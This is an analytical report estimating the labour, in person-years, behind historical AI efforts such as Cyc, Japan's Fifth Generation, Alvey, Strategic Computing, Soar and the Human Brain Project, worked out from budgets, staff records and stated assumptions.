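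Later entries did become cheaper. Liu calculates about $5 per entry from 1990 to 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. At $100,000 per person-year, $5 pays for a little over five minutes of work and 70 cents for 45 seconds. Software helped lower the cost. One tool led the writer step by step from "horse" up to "physical object" to find the most general version of a statement that still held, and another pointed out existing entries that seemed to contradict a new one.

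Liu sees two possible reasons for the drop. Cyc's existing knowledge may have made new knowledge easier to add, as Lenat had predicted from the start. Or the work may have shifted to customers' business rules, which were already written down and are easier to formalise than common sense. The second reason seems more likely to explain most of the drop, since 45 seconds is very little time to think of a general rule, write it in logic and check it.

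The number of entries is a poor measure of what the staff achieved, and Lenat called the exact count a red herring. For example, Cyc must be able to conclude that no moose is a mouse. Writing a separate rule for each such pair among the 10,000 most common types of living things would take about a hundred million rules. The staff instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and wrote one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. This added only one entry to the count, although finding the rule was worth more than years of typing.

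The count also excludes the programming. Cyc had 20 specialised reasoning programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, because its most general one was far too slow. The staff eventually noticed that the general program had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and switched it off. Some of the 3.6 million hours went into programming, so the true average per entry was below seven minutes. The output therefore gives no good reason to reject the total of 2,000 person-years, but it can't confirm it either, because nobody knows how long an average entry took.

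### Two views of the result

Lenat thought the work had largely succeeded. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Lucid, a new company working with the Cleveland Clinic and banks to put Cyc to commercial use. Lenat attributed the timing to "the doneness of Cyc". He said most of what remained to add was knowledge of particular fields such as finance or oncology.

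Seven years later, Lenat and Marcus argued that Cyc could make up for the faults of large language models, the trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce plausible text that is sometimes wrong, and they cannot trace an answer back to its grounds, whereas Cyc can list every statement behind an answer and where it came from. The two systems could also check each other, since a language model's claim would be suspect if no logical argument supported it, and a conclusion from Cyc would be suspect if nothing like it appeared in human writing. Language models might also translate English into Cyc's logic, which Cyc does badly.

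This was a proposal, and its examples of mistakes come from the models of 2023. When Lenat and Marcus asked about Romeo and Juliet, for instance, ChatGPT answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, so Cyc would have less to correct, but the argument about tracing an answer to its grounds still holds.

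Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Cyc was meant to begin learning for itself once people had written enough entries. In 1990 Lenat expected to reach that point by 1995. In 1995 he had high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he expected members of the public to help bring Cyc to 100 million entries by 2007, which he thought was about as much as a typical person knows. Cyc has about 30 million and still doesn't learn by reading.

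Liu searched for applications of Cyc and found detailed descriptions of only two, the terrorism database and the Cleveland Clinic system. In both, users typed a question and then had to choose among Cyc's interpretations of it. Liu found no results for Cyc on public tests of language understanding, and saw nothing in the known commercial uses that an ordinary database company couldn't have supplied.

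Some of this relies on a lack of published evidence, but Cycorp kept most of its work secret, and a customer can find a system useful without publishing anything about it. Stanford Magazine's obituary of Lenat, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, gives a more favorable view of Cyc's influence. In it, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, says that techniques rooted in the project, such as ways of reasoning at large scale and of representing context, have touched most people's lives.

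The missed forecasts are harder to explain away because Lenat set the standard himself. He had expected that a million hand-written entries would let Cyc start gathering knowledge through reading and machine learning in the mid-1990s. When Cyc had tens of millions, the staff were still checking each new one by hand. Cyc may well have been "done" in 2016 as a broad store of common sense, but it could not educate itself, which was the reason for building the store. This does not settle whether Cyc's record counts against hand-written knowledge in general.

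In 2026, after its founder's death, Cycorp was still based in Austin, Texas, and selling Cyc for hospital operations and supply chains. ZoomInfo now classes it as a healthcare software company, with more than 200 hospitals as users and revenue of less than $5 million a year. At $150,000 per person, that revenue would pay for no more than 33 people, fewer than the 50 or so listed in the directories. At least one of these figures is probably wrong or out of date. Cyc may still be receiving 30 to 50 person-years of work annually, much of it presumably for hospitals.

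## Government programmes: turning budgets into labour

Cyc spent its first decade at the Microelectronics and Computer Corporation (MCC), which American electronics companies founded in 1983, soon after Japan began a national project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Britain and the United States also started government programmes partly in response to Japan's project. Good records survive of the budgets these programmes announced, but there are few records of the people they paid. Estimates of their labour therefore usually have to start from the announced budget, which is nearly always too large for this purpose because it can include computer chips, large machines, contributions that companies had yet to make, and research that had little to do with AI.

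### MCC, speech understanding and Alvey

MCC was a private consortium, but *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) gives both its staff and its budget, so it is a convenient place to start. In 1989 it had about 400 people and a budget of $70 million a year, or $175,000 per person. This is a loaded cost from the right country, decade and industry, though it is probably a little high for software because MCC also did research on chips. In 1986 prices, it is about $155,000.

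Only a small part of MCC worked on AI. Its research covered software tools, chip packaging, chip design and advanced computer architectures. The architecture area had three laboratories, one of them for AI and knowledge-based systems. If the four areas were equal in size and so were the three laboratories, about 100 of MCC's 400 people worked on architectures, and about 33 of those worked on AI. Even with 400 staff from the beginning, MCC could have supplied no more than 2,800 person-years by the end of 1989, of which between 230 and 700 would have gone into AI.

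DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme ran from 1971 to 1976. Lawrence Roberts, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could understand continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), his advisers recommended aiming instead for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow it with another five.

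Nearly all of that $15 million paid for work on AI. American consumer prices rose about 2.8-fold between 1973 and 1989, so MCC's cost per person corresponds to about $63,000 in the middle of the speech programme. At that rate the money paid for about 240 person-years, or between 170 and 330 if the cost estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way. This is an average of about 48 full-time workers, spread over five main groups at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, with some smaller contracts elsewhere. Each main group therefore had fewer than ten people on average. The programme as a whole received about a third as much labour as CALO.

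Britain's Alvey Programme began in June 1983 to get companies and universities to work together on the technology that British industry would need. Its size is usually given as £350 million, but the government provided only £200 million of that. Companies had to pay at least half the cost of their own research, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. A company can meet such a requirement with staff it already employs, so the £350 million is the better basis for estimating total labour, and the £200 million for estimating the labour the programme added.

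Allocating and spending the money took years. In July 1985, two years into a five-year programme, a minister told Parliament that £133 million of the £200 million had been allocated to 192 approved projects. Hansard (1985) records that those projects had spent £10 million of it by the end of June. Some were still waiting for companies and universities to sign agreements with each other.

| Alvey money, mid-1985 | Amount |
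|---|---|
| Announced, including industry's share | £350 million |
| Committed by the government | £200 million |
| Allocated to projects | £133 million |
| Spent | £10 million |

Cusumano puts the programme at 2,000 researchers on 200 projects. Over five years, that would be 10,000 person-years, but spending started too slowly for that to be right. At MCC's cost of £86,000 per person-year, converted at $1.80 to the pound, £10 million would have paid 2,000 people for three weeks. Companies often claim their money some time after doing the work, which explains part of the delay, but most of the labour must have come in the last three years. If 2,000 researchers worked full-time for those three years, the total would be 6,000 person-years. Dividing the £350 million budget by MCC's cost gives about 4,100 person-years, but British researchers probably cost less, so the budget would have bought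 more labour. A range of 4,000 to 6,000 person-years seems reasonable for the whole programme, or 20 to 30 for the average project.

Most of that labour did not go into AI. Hansard (1983) lists four areas: software engineering, very large-scale chips, interfaces between people and machines, and "intelligent knowledge based systems", the British name for much of AI. An answer in Hansard (1985) says software engineering was due to receive £40 million, a fifth of the government's money. If knowledge-based systems received the same share, they got between 800 and 1,200 person-years. The interface area included some speech and image recognition, which would add to the AI total.

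Some of the money also went on computers that set the research back. In *The Alvey Programme*, a critical review of a book by the programme's director, Ostler (1990) describes a bulk purchase of new and untried machines from the British company GEC. The director himself called it an expensive mistake. Ostler, who had worked for the programme's successor, complained that nobody had counted the money or working years wasted.

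### Japan's Fifth Generation, worked both ways

The Fifth Generation project aimed to build a computer for reasoning. A programmer would give it facts and rules in a logical language, and about a thousand processors working in parallel would draw the conclusions, making 100 million to a billion inferences per second. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up an institute in Tokyo, ICOT, to run the project. The project began in 1982 as a ten-year plan and ended in March 1993, after a one-year extension.

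MITI originally proposed about ¥100 billion and expected companies to contribute. Cusumano explains that the companies agreed to send researchers at the government's expense but declined to put in money, and the budget came to about half the proposal. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives the amounts by stage: ¥8 billion for the first three years, ¥22 billion for the next four, ¥21 billion for the three after that and ¥3.6 billion for the last. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million at ¥130 to the dollar.

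Cusumano reports that ICOT had 50 researchers at the start and 90 in 1989. If the number rose steadily between those years, stayed at 90 until 1991 and averaged 60 in the final year, ICOT supplied about 800 person-years. Dividing the budget by that total gives ¥68 million, or about $520,000, per person-year. That is more than three times MCC's cost per person-year in 1986 prices, so either ICOT was extraordinarily expensive or many of the people on the project worked elsewhere.

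Subcontractors employed some of the staff on Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project, and a table in Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, lists them alongside the staff of ICOT, the institute that ran the project. The table also covers the two-year follow-on project, which adapted the software to ordinary computers, so it shows staffing as the money ran out.

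| Fiscal year | Budget (¥ billion) | ICOT staff | Company staff | Budget per ICOT member (¥ million) | Budget per person (¥ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 | 80 | 12.2 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 | 200 | 60 | 13.8 |
| 1993 (follow-on) | 1.3 | 40 | 50 | 33 | 14.4 |
| 1994 (follow-on) | 1.3 | 40 | 50 | 33 | 14.4 |

In 1991 the companies had more than five times as many people on the project as ICOT did. The companies' staffing figures for the 1980s are missing. If their numbers rose steadily from zero in 1982 to 500 in 1991, and then fell to 200, the companies supplied up to 2,700 person-years and the whole project received up to 3,500.

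Estimating labour from the budget requires a loaded cost per person-year. MCC's figure of $155,000 is about ¥20 million, which gives 2,700 person-years for the whole budget. This figure is a weak basis for the estimate because it is American and the yen roughly doubled in value against the dollar during the project. The project also built several generations of its own computers. If building them took a quarter of the budget, on top of the equipment spending already included in the loaded cost, the budget paid for only about 2,000 person-years.

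| Route | Calculation | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| ICOT's staff only | 560 to 1989, then 90 + 90 + 60 | 800 |
| ICOT and companies, all full time | 800 + 2,700 | 3,500 |
| ICOT full time, companies half time | 800 + 1,350 | 2,150 |
| Budget | ¥54.15 billion ÷ ¥20 million | 2,700 |
| Budget, less a quarter for machines | ¥40.6 billion ÷ ¥20 million | 2,000 |
| MITI's original proposal | ¥100 billion ÷ ¥20 million | 5,000 |

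The highest figure is more than six times the lowest, and nearly all of the gap comes from two mistakes. Counting only ICOT leaves out the companies, and using the first proposal includes money that never arrived. The other four estimates are within a factor of two of each other, but this doesn't cross-check the result, because the early company staff numbers and the loaded cost are both guesses. The best estimate is 2,000 to 3,500 person-years, and the evidence is graded as inferred.

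Ishikawa mentions around 100 young engineers at ICOT, which fits Uchida's table. But Michard, who reported on the project's conference in 1992, gives about 200 people, including foreign visitors. Some of those 200 may have been company staff working at ICOT, in which case the larger totals already include them.

How much of this was AI depends on the definition. Ostler points out that the project was always strongest in computer design and logic programming, with knowledge-based systems as one possible use. In its final stage the project had more than 50 research themes, about 20 of them applications, such as a program for legal reasoning. Counting only attempts to make a machine do something intelligent might exclude well over half the labour. Including all of it is more sensible here, because the builders thought fast logical inference was the way to AI, and the machines had little other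 purpose.

### Strategic Computing's changes of direction

DARPA used the Japanese project to win money from Congress for the Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983. Its managers planned faster chips, computers with many processors, and AI software that would run on them. They also planned three military applications to show that the parts worked together: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a battle management system for the Navy.

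The National Research Council gives the commitment to Strategic Computing as $1 billion over ten years, while Cusumano puts it at $600 million over five years. Neither figure measures AI spending specifically. The Council's table of federal funding for AI research comes closer, and it lists totals with and without Strategic Computing.

| Federal AI funding ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | Total |
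|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 | 1,045.7 |
| Without it | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 | 610.7 |
| Difference | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 | 435 |

The difference of $435 million would pay for about 2,800 person-years at $155,000 each, or between 2,200 and 3,500 at costs of $200,000 and $125,000 respectively. The headline $1 billion would pay for 6,500. Even the estimate of 2,800 may be too high, since the Council warns that such budget categories are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. DARPA's own staff also doubted the programme's documents. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), quotes the two historians on their interviews at the agency. They asked for one programme document that a reader could take at face value, and nobody could think of any.

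About 60 per cent of the programme's money went to industry through contracts that DARPA could end, so those 2,800 person-years were not one long attempt to build an intelligent machine. The programme's work on expert systems shows how quickly a contract could end. In 1983 DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system that all three military applications could use. It was to have 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 a second, whereas existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

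The labour this implied could already be estimated from MYCIN, a 1970s program that helped doctors diagnose blood infections, which had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that pace, 30,000 rules would need about 1,260 person-years, nearly half the AI labour that Strategic Computing funded in its first five years. MYCIN took 76 hours per rule, against the 80 minutes Lenat later reported for Cyc, because MYCIN's builders were also inventing the method. DARPA hoped that better tools would make rules much faster to write.

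Two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, had the contracts to develop the general system. By 1987 a new manager, Jacob Schwartz, was preparing to end both. The teams working on the applications turned to custom software for their own problems. The hardware improved about as much as DARPA had hoped, but expert systems did not become easier to enlarge, so there was no suitable software for the faster machines. In the early 1990s the managers kept the parts that had worked, especially parallel computers, and continued under the name "high performance computing". They changed the goal from machine intelligence to "grand challenges" such as weather modelling.

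Two contractors therefore worked on the general-purpose expert system for roughly four of Strategic Computing's ten years. A person-year total for the whole programme does not show this.

Continuity was a problem elsewhere too. In Britain, the knowledge-based systems part of Alvey was meant to follow a ten-year strategy, but Ostler, who was responsible for that area from 1988 to 1990, found that nobody remembered it. The successor programme had less than £60 million over three years, compared with Alvey's £200 million over five. At MCC, each member chose which research to fund, and managers had to keep selling the work to them. The managers had expected members to supply many of the researchers, but in 1988 only about 30 per cent came from member companies.

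The Fifth Generation came closest to a sustained effort. It had one institute, one central design and common technical targets for eleven years. But its first logic programming language, Prolog, turned out to be poorly suited to parallel machines, so ICOT designed another and rebuilt its plans around it. Companies also took their researchers back after a few years. According to Uchida, many had been at ICOT for four or five years by the end, longer than usual. If the average stay was four years, about 200 people contributed ICOT's 800 person-years.

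A long research effort can also span several programmes without belonging to any one of them. James and Janet Baker became interested in speech recognition as graduate students in 1970. They moved to Carnegie Mellon, where DARPA's speech programme was funding research, and developed a statistical method that left out most of the knowledge of language that other groups were trying to build into their systems. They then worked at IBM and at a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon before founding Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA gave Dragon a contract in 1986, and in 1997 the company released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. A count of the speech programme's labour includes only the Bakers' years at Carnegie Mellon, whereas a count of their own work would cover 27 years, two DARPA programmes and at least four employers.

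These are the resulting estimates for AI labour, all graded as inferred.

| Programme | Money announced | Staff recorded | AI labour (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Understanding Research, 1971–76 | $15 million | None found | 170–330 |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–93 | ¥100 billion proposed, ¥54 billion provided | 590 in 1991 | 2,000–3,500 |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | $1 billion | None found | 2,200–3,500 (1984–88 only) |
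| Alvey, 1983–88 | £350 million | About 2,000 | 800–1,200 |
| MCC, 1983–89 | $70 million a year | About 400 | 230–700 |

### Whether the programmes failed

Most of these programmes fell short of their stated goals. DARPA ended the speech programme without the five-year extension that Roberts had planned. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but DARPA and the research groups had never settled the details of the test, so they could not agree whether HARPY had passed. SRI and its partner never tested their system. Strategic Computing's driverless vehicles were slow and coped poorly with small changes in the road or scenery.

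The Fifth Generation project delivered its hardware. Its largest parallel machine had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, and one theorem-proving program sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors it used. But the main software ran only on the project's parallel machines, which hardly anyone outside the project had. A committee that MITI set up to judge the results thought highly of the research but concluded that companies could not turn it into products within a few years. The follow-on project partly addressed these problems by moving the software to ordinary Unix computers and giving it away.

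Defenders of the programmes point mainly to the people who came out of them. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, likens ICOT to a graduate school for engineers who would later manage their own research groups. ICOT let its researchers use electronic mail and work with rival companies, which Japanese companies rarely allowed in the early 1980s. *Evaluation Report*, another review, says that hundreds of young researchers learned the latest methods through the project. About 30 people left ICOT or its partner companies for major universities between 1991 and 1993. Oakley, Alvey's director, makes a similar case in *Look Back in Alvey*. He credits the programme with a pool of skilled technologists and better cooperation between universities and industry, but admits that few commercially successful products had followed. He blames high interest rates, among other things, for discouraging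 companies from investing. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* adds that the programme attracted leading scientists back to Britain.

Some of the praise for ICOT should be discounted, because many of the surviving judgements come from foreign researchers at a single workshop in June 1992, most of whom worked on logic programming themselves. Shapiro (1992), who was one of them, compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, since speaker after speaker praised the project and asked for it to continue. The reviews were not all favourable, though. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* says that the last four years went mostly into building prototypes of ideas from the middle of the project. If so, around half of the labour came after most of the new ideas, because those years also had the largest staff.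 *Report on ICOT* acknowledges that ICOT did not solve "the AI problem" but adds that nobody else had either.

The claim about training is believable, but it is hard to say how much of the learning to credit to the programmes, since a good engineer who spent four years at ICOT would also have learned something elsewhere. Tick himself wondered, later in the same *ICOT Evaluation Report*, whether creating such a network of people required a national project of this size.

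The case for the tools is stronger, because people can trace them into later work. The Bakers' statistical approach became the basis of commercial speech recognition for many years. Strategic Computing helped prove that computers with thousands of processors could work and sell, and *ARPA and SCI* traces today's self-driving cars back to Strategic Computing's vehicles through DARPA's later races. DART, one of Strategic Computing's planning programs, helped organise American supplies for the Gulf War of 1991. DARPA's director at the time said it had paid back 30 years of the agency's investment in AI within months. That is the agency's estimate of its own success, and even if it is right, DART was a scheduling program for one customer, much narrower than the general-purpose expert system that DARPA set out to build.

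### A national programme today

Governments now spend much of their AI money on computing, so dividing a budget by the cost of a person-year overstates labour more than it used to. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The government allotted 45.6 billion rupees (44 per cent) to computing power, 19.4 billion to financing start-ups and 8.8 billion to training people in AI skills. The parts most likely to pay people to build AI systems are a research centre, applications, datasets and safety work, which together receive 28.8 billion. Dividing the full commitment by any loaded cost per person-year would therefore overstate the labour by a factor of about 3.6.

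Spending also began slowly, as it had with Alvey. The government budgeted 5.5 billion rupees for the mission's first year, 2024–25, and later revised this down to 1.7 billion, which is itself an estimate made before the year ended. It then budgeted 20 billion for 2025–26. Start-ups that use the mission's subsidised computers also employ their own staff, and the mission's budget doesn't include most of their wages. Estimating the labour would require the number of staff at the research centre and the companies, and the share of their time that the mission paid for.

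## Academic projects: counting part-time and student work

A few university groups have worked on a single AI design for longer than any government programme has lasted. They have relied on a succession of grants, with one or two professors in charge and doctoral students doing much of the building. Hardly anyone works on the design full time, and no single budget covers it, so an estimate has to start from who worked on it, for how many years, and for how much of each week.

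### Soar and its relatives

Soar is a cognitive architecture, meaning the parts of an artificial mind that stay the same from task to task: its memories and its ways of making decisions and learning. Programmers add knowledge for each task. John Laird and his doctoral adviser, Allen Newell, started Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s, and Paul Rosenbloom, another of Newell's students, soon joined them.

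*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains how Soar chooses what to do. Suppose a robot has to build a tower of blocks. Some of Soar's rules propose moves, such as taking a free block off a stack. Others compare the proposals, and a fixed procedure picks one. If the rules don't determine which of two moves is better, Soar reaches an impasse and treats the choice as a new problem, which it might solve by working out where each move would lead. It then stores the result as a new rule, a process called chunking, so that it can decide at once next time.

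ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon, also runs on rules. Equations determine which rule the program applies and how quickly it recalls a fact, so researchers can compare its behaviour with that of people doing the same task. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, attributes the difference to their goals, which are modelling human behaviour for ACT-R and building general AI agents for Soar.

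NARS, a much smaller project, is a reasoning system meant to try to solve any problem it can represent, though it may not succeed. Pei Wang's online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which he still updates, groups it with designs that treat intelligence as a form of rationality. Wang, of Temple University, has developed NARS since the 1990s, mostly with his own students. SNePS, a University at Buffalo program that stores knowledge as a network of linked statements, was developed in much the same way for decades.

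### Soar's person-years, step by step

Soar has the best records of these projects, though none of them gives anyone's hours. Every time share below is an assumption.

The leaders' involvement is the easiest to date. According to the University of Michigan's *Report of Faculty Retirement* (2022), Laird worked on Soar from 1981 and taught at Michigan from 1986 to 2022. He also held administrative posts for nearly all of 1993 to 2006, first as director of the AI laboratory and then as associate chair of his department. A reasonable guess is that Soar took 30 per cent of his time in those administrative years, half in his other years as a professor, and 80 per cent when he was a student, an industrial researcher or retired from teaching. That averages about half his time over 45 years. Newell worked on Soar until he died in 1992. Rosenbloom says in his memoir, *In Search of Insight* (2025),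 that Soar was his main focus for a decade and a half.

Students supplied more of Soar's labour than anyone else. *Publications*, a list on the project's website, has eleven doctoral theses between 2010 and 2025, and Laird's references add two more from Michigan. That is about 0.8 a year over 16 years. If Michigan's students finished at the same rate from 1991 to 2009, there were another 15. Rosenbloom names seven students who completed doctorates with him at Stanford and the University of Southern California (USC), although some of their topics were only inspired by Soar. Adding a guess of ten for Carnegie Mellon brings the total to 45 doctorates.

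A thesis takes perhaps five and a half years, but students also take courses, teach and get stuck. Rosenbloom remembers at least a year of "essentially no progress" on the thesis that Soar's chunking came from. During that period he put much of his energy into a program that reached world-championship level at the board game Othello. A time share of 0.7 allows for such interruptions and delays.

The staff are harder to trace. An appeal for donations on Benefunder describes Laird's team as graduate students and one research programmer. In the 1990s the groups at Michigan and USC also used Soar to simulate military pilots for large exercises that ended in 1998. Rosenbloom hired three researchers for this, and a 1999 article from the Michigan group has five authors besides Laird. The estimate counts all eight as working full time for five years. By May 2022, when he retired from Michigan, Laird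 was also co-director of the Center for Integrated Cognition, which continues the work on Soar. Four colleagues regularly write papers with him.

| Group | Calculation | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Laird, 1981–2025 | 45 years × 0.5 | 22 |
| Newell, 1981–92 | 12 years × 0.4 | 5 |
| Rosenbloom, 1983–97 | 15 years × 0.6 | 9 |
| Newell's successor at Carnegie Mellon | 4 years × 0.5 | 2 |
| Doctoral students | 45 theses × 5.5 years × 0.7 | 173 |
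| Programmers | One at Michigan for 36 years, one at Carnegie Mellon for 12 | 48 |
| Military simulation staff | 8 people × 5 years | 40 |
| Center for Integrated Cognition | 4 people × 4 years × 0.5 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **307** |

The groups that built Soar therefore supplied about 310 person-years by the end of 2025, an average of seven full-time equivalents, with a peak of probably about 20 in the mid-1990s. Most of the uncertainty is in the students' row. The total would be 235 person-years if a thesis took four and a half years at half time, and almost 400 if it took six and a half years at 90 per cent. A fair range is 200 to 450, and the evidence is graded as inferred. The table implies that about 60 people worked on Soar, which is consistent with Laird's description of it as the work of "dozens of researchers".

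Nearly all of this labour went into mechanisms and demonstrations, and very little into general knowledge, which Cyc's staff spent their time on. Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities that a general mind should have and gave it eight passes, five partial passes and two failures. One of the failures was common sense, because nobody had given Soar a large store of it. Even so, he wrote that after 40 years "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". Rosie, a Soar agent that learns new tasks from spoken or written instructions, makes little progress unless a person guides it closely.

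### Users and the spin-off company

According to Rosenbloom, the community of Soar researchers had grown to over 100 people by the early 1990s. Multiplying 100 people by 45 years would give 4,500 person-years, about fifteen times the estimate above, but many of these people used Soar part-time and for their own purposes.

Whether to count work by outside groups depends on what it changed. Soar's website lists groups that have used it to play poker, to guide visitors around a virtual world, and to help a sales team choose deburring tools. Such work can reveal faults in Soar but does not change its architecture. Laird notes that users never touch the underlying C and C++ code. A group at the University of Portland is harder to classify because it tries to improve Soar's memory for past events but does much of the work outside Soar.

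The company is a bigger problem because it employed far more people than the university ever did. Laird helped found Soar Technology, or SoarTech, in 1998 to continue the military work. Concentrate's *Soar Technology's real smarts creates artificial intelligence, and jobs* reports five employees at the start and 35 about a decade later. Two undated company profiles, Built In NYC's *Soar Technology, LLC* and Innovations of the World's *SoarTech*, list 113 and 135 employees. If staff numbers rose steadily from five in 1998 to 35 in 2008 and 120 in 2025, SoarTech has used about 1,500 person-years. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its work involves Soar, because it also sells training, cyber and medical products and some of its staff are former military experts.

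| Boundary | Assumption | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the groups that built Soar | As above | 310 |
| Outside users | 40 people at quarter time for 35 years | 350 |
| SoarTech | Half of all its labour | 760 |
| Wide total | | 1,420 |

The wide total could be about 1,000 to 2,200 person-years, depending on whether a quarter or all of SoarTech's labour counts. The narrow boundary is better for judging how far anyone has developed Soar. It follows the rule used for Cyc, which left out work that only one customer could use.

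The narrow total includes 40 person-years of military simulation work from before 1998 but excludes similar work that SoarTech did afterwards. The earlier work counts because the university groups extended Soar while doing it, so that it could act in real time and work in teams. Without that work, the total is about 270 person-years.

The choice between Soar's narrow and wide totals matters most when comparing Soar with Cyc. Cyc's reported 2,000 person-years include all of Cycorp's customer work, so the fair comparison is with Soar's wide total. Soar's narrow total should be compared with the 800 to 1,050 person-years that advanced Cyc's original aim.

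ACT-R's core has probably received about as much work as Soar's, perhaps 200 to 500 person-years, but this is little better than a guess. It assumes an average of four to ten full-time equivalents over five decades, counting the earlier versions from the 1970s. It is also harder than with Soar to decide which work belongs to the core. Psychologists' main work with ACT-R is modeling how people solve puzzles, remember lists and control aircraft, and running experiments to test the models. This work adds only indirectly to a design for a general mind.

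For NARS, half of one professor's time for 30 years comes to 15 person-years, and two students, each at 70% of full time for 20 years, add 28. That suggests a total of 25 to 70 person-years. All three estimates are graded as inferred.

### Why grant budgets mislead

CALO's budget was a better guide to its labour than its headcount, but university grants are a much less reliable guide to labour. Börner, Scrivner and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things*, found 1,075 AI awards from the US National Science Foundation that were active between 1998 and 2017, worth $494 million in total, or about $460,000 each on average.

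At the industrial rate used for CALO, $200,000 per person-year, the award would pay for 2.3 person-years. If a doctoral student costs the grant $80,000 a year in stipend, tuition and overheads, the award would instead pay for almost six years, or about one doctorate. Counting 0.7 of the student's time gives 4 person-years, so using the industrial rate would miss over 40 per cent of the work. It would miss more if a fellowship or teaching post paid the student, because the grant would then pay nothing for that labour.

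A professor's time can disappear from a project's budget even though the professor's work hasn't changed. When Rosenbloom held junior research posts, outside grants and contracts funded his pay. After he became a tenured professor at USC in 1991, the university presumably paid most of his salary. He was still working on Soar, but a count based on grants would show him leaving the project.

Adding up awards can also count the same money twice. Of the AI awards that Börner and colleagues found, 146 were also robotics awards. If each was the size of the average AI award, adding the totals for the two fields would count roughly $67 million twice. A laboratory's grants overlap in the same way when one award pays a student whose program runs on Soar and also controls a robot. A single grant also seldom covers a whole design. Laird's (2005) *Research in Architectural Approaches to the Integration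 of Empirical, Analytic, and Episodic Learning* reports on a one-year DARPA contract for work on Soar. Anyone estimating effort from funding would need to find dozens of such awards and decide how much of each went to Soar.

### When the leader leaves

Academic projects depend heavily on the few people who stay. Rosenbloom says that most of the students who trained on Soar went on to good careers elsewhere and did not continue with it. When a student leaves, the project loses years of experience, and the next student has to start by learning the system. The 173 person-years of student work therefore include a lot of time spent learning, which a company with a stable staff would partly avoid.

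Newell seems to have seen the danger early. When Laird and Rosenbloom decided to leave Pittsburgh in 1984, he told them that staying was in the national interest. They left, but both kept working on Soar, so the project gained new sites. After Newell's death, Jill Fain Lehman, who had led the work on language, ran the Carnegie Mellon group for a few years before it wound down.

Rosenbloom stopped working on Soar in the late 1990s, burnt out and unable to see how to extend it while keeping it simple, which left Laird as its only leader. Laird gave up the rule that each major ability should have at most one module, and added new memories and ways of learning. He retired from Michigan in 2022, but two more Michigan theses followed, in 2024 and 2025, and he and his colleagues at the new centre were still publishing in 2026. Ending the count at his retirement would therefore leave out several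 years of work, though assuming that a project keeps its staff for as long as its website stays up would overcount.

### Brain simulation on a larger scale

Blue Brain and the European Human Brain Project were academic too, but they had far more money. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) ranked them, DeepMind and OpenAI as the four largest projects of their kind.

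The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded Blue Brain in 2005 at EPFL, a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, and the project ran until the end of 2024. It aimed to simulate brain tissue cell by cell, beginning with a small piece of rat cortex. A 2015 paper on that simulation had 82 authors. In the project's later years, the Swiss government gave it roughly 20 million francs a year, enough for 100 people at 200,000 francs each, or fewer after supercomputer costs. If Blue Brain had about 40 people before 2013 and 80 to 100 from then on, it would have used about 1,300 to 1,500 person-years. Because these staffing figures are mostly guesswork, 1,000 to 1,800 is a safer range.

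The Human Brain Project, which Markram also helped to start, ran from October 2013 to September 2023. It was originally planned to cost more than €1 billion, but the final cost was about €600 million. The European Union paid €406 million of that, and the participating countries and institutions paid most of the rest. About 500 scientists at more than 100 institutions took part.

If 500 people had worked full-time on the Human Brain Project for ten years, they would have contributed 5,000 person-years. Dividing the budget by €120,000 per person-year gives the same total, but the match is misleading because many of the 500 had other research and teaching, and part of the money bought computers. If they spent between half and all of their time on the project on average, it used 2,500 to 5,000 person-years. Even the lower figure averages 250 person-years a year, nearly as much labour as Soar's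 builders used in 45 years.

Much of the work had little to do with intelligence. The project began with a dozen research areas, including medical data, ethics and general computing services. Five of them aimed to simulate or understand intelligence: cognition, theory, brain simulation, brain-like chips, and robots with simulated brains. If the areas were equal in size, these five received about 1,000 to 2,000 person-years.

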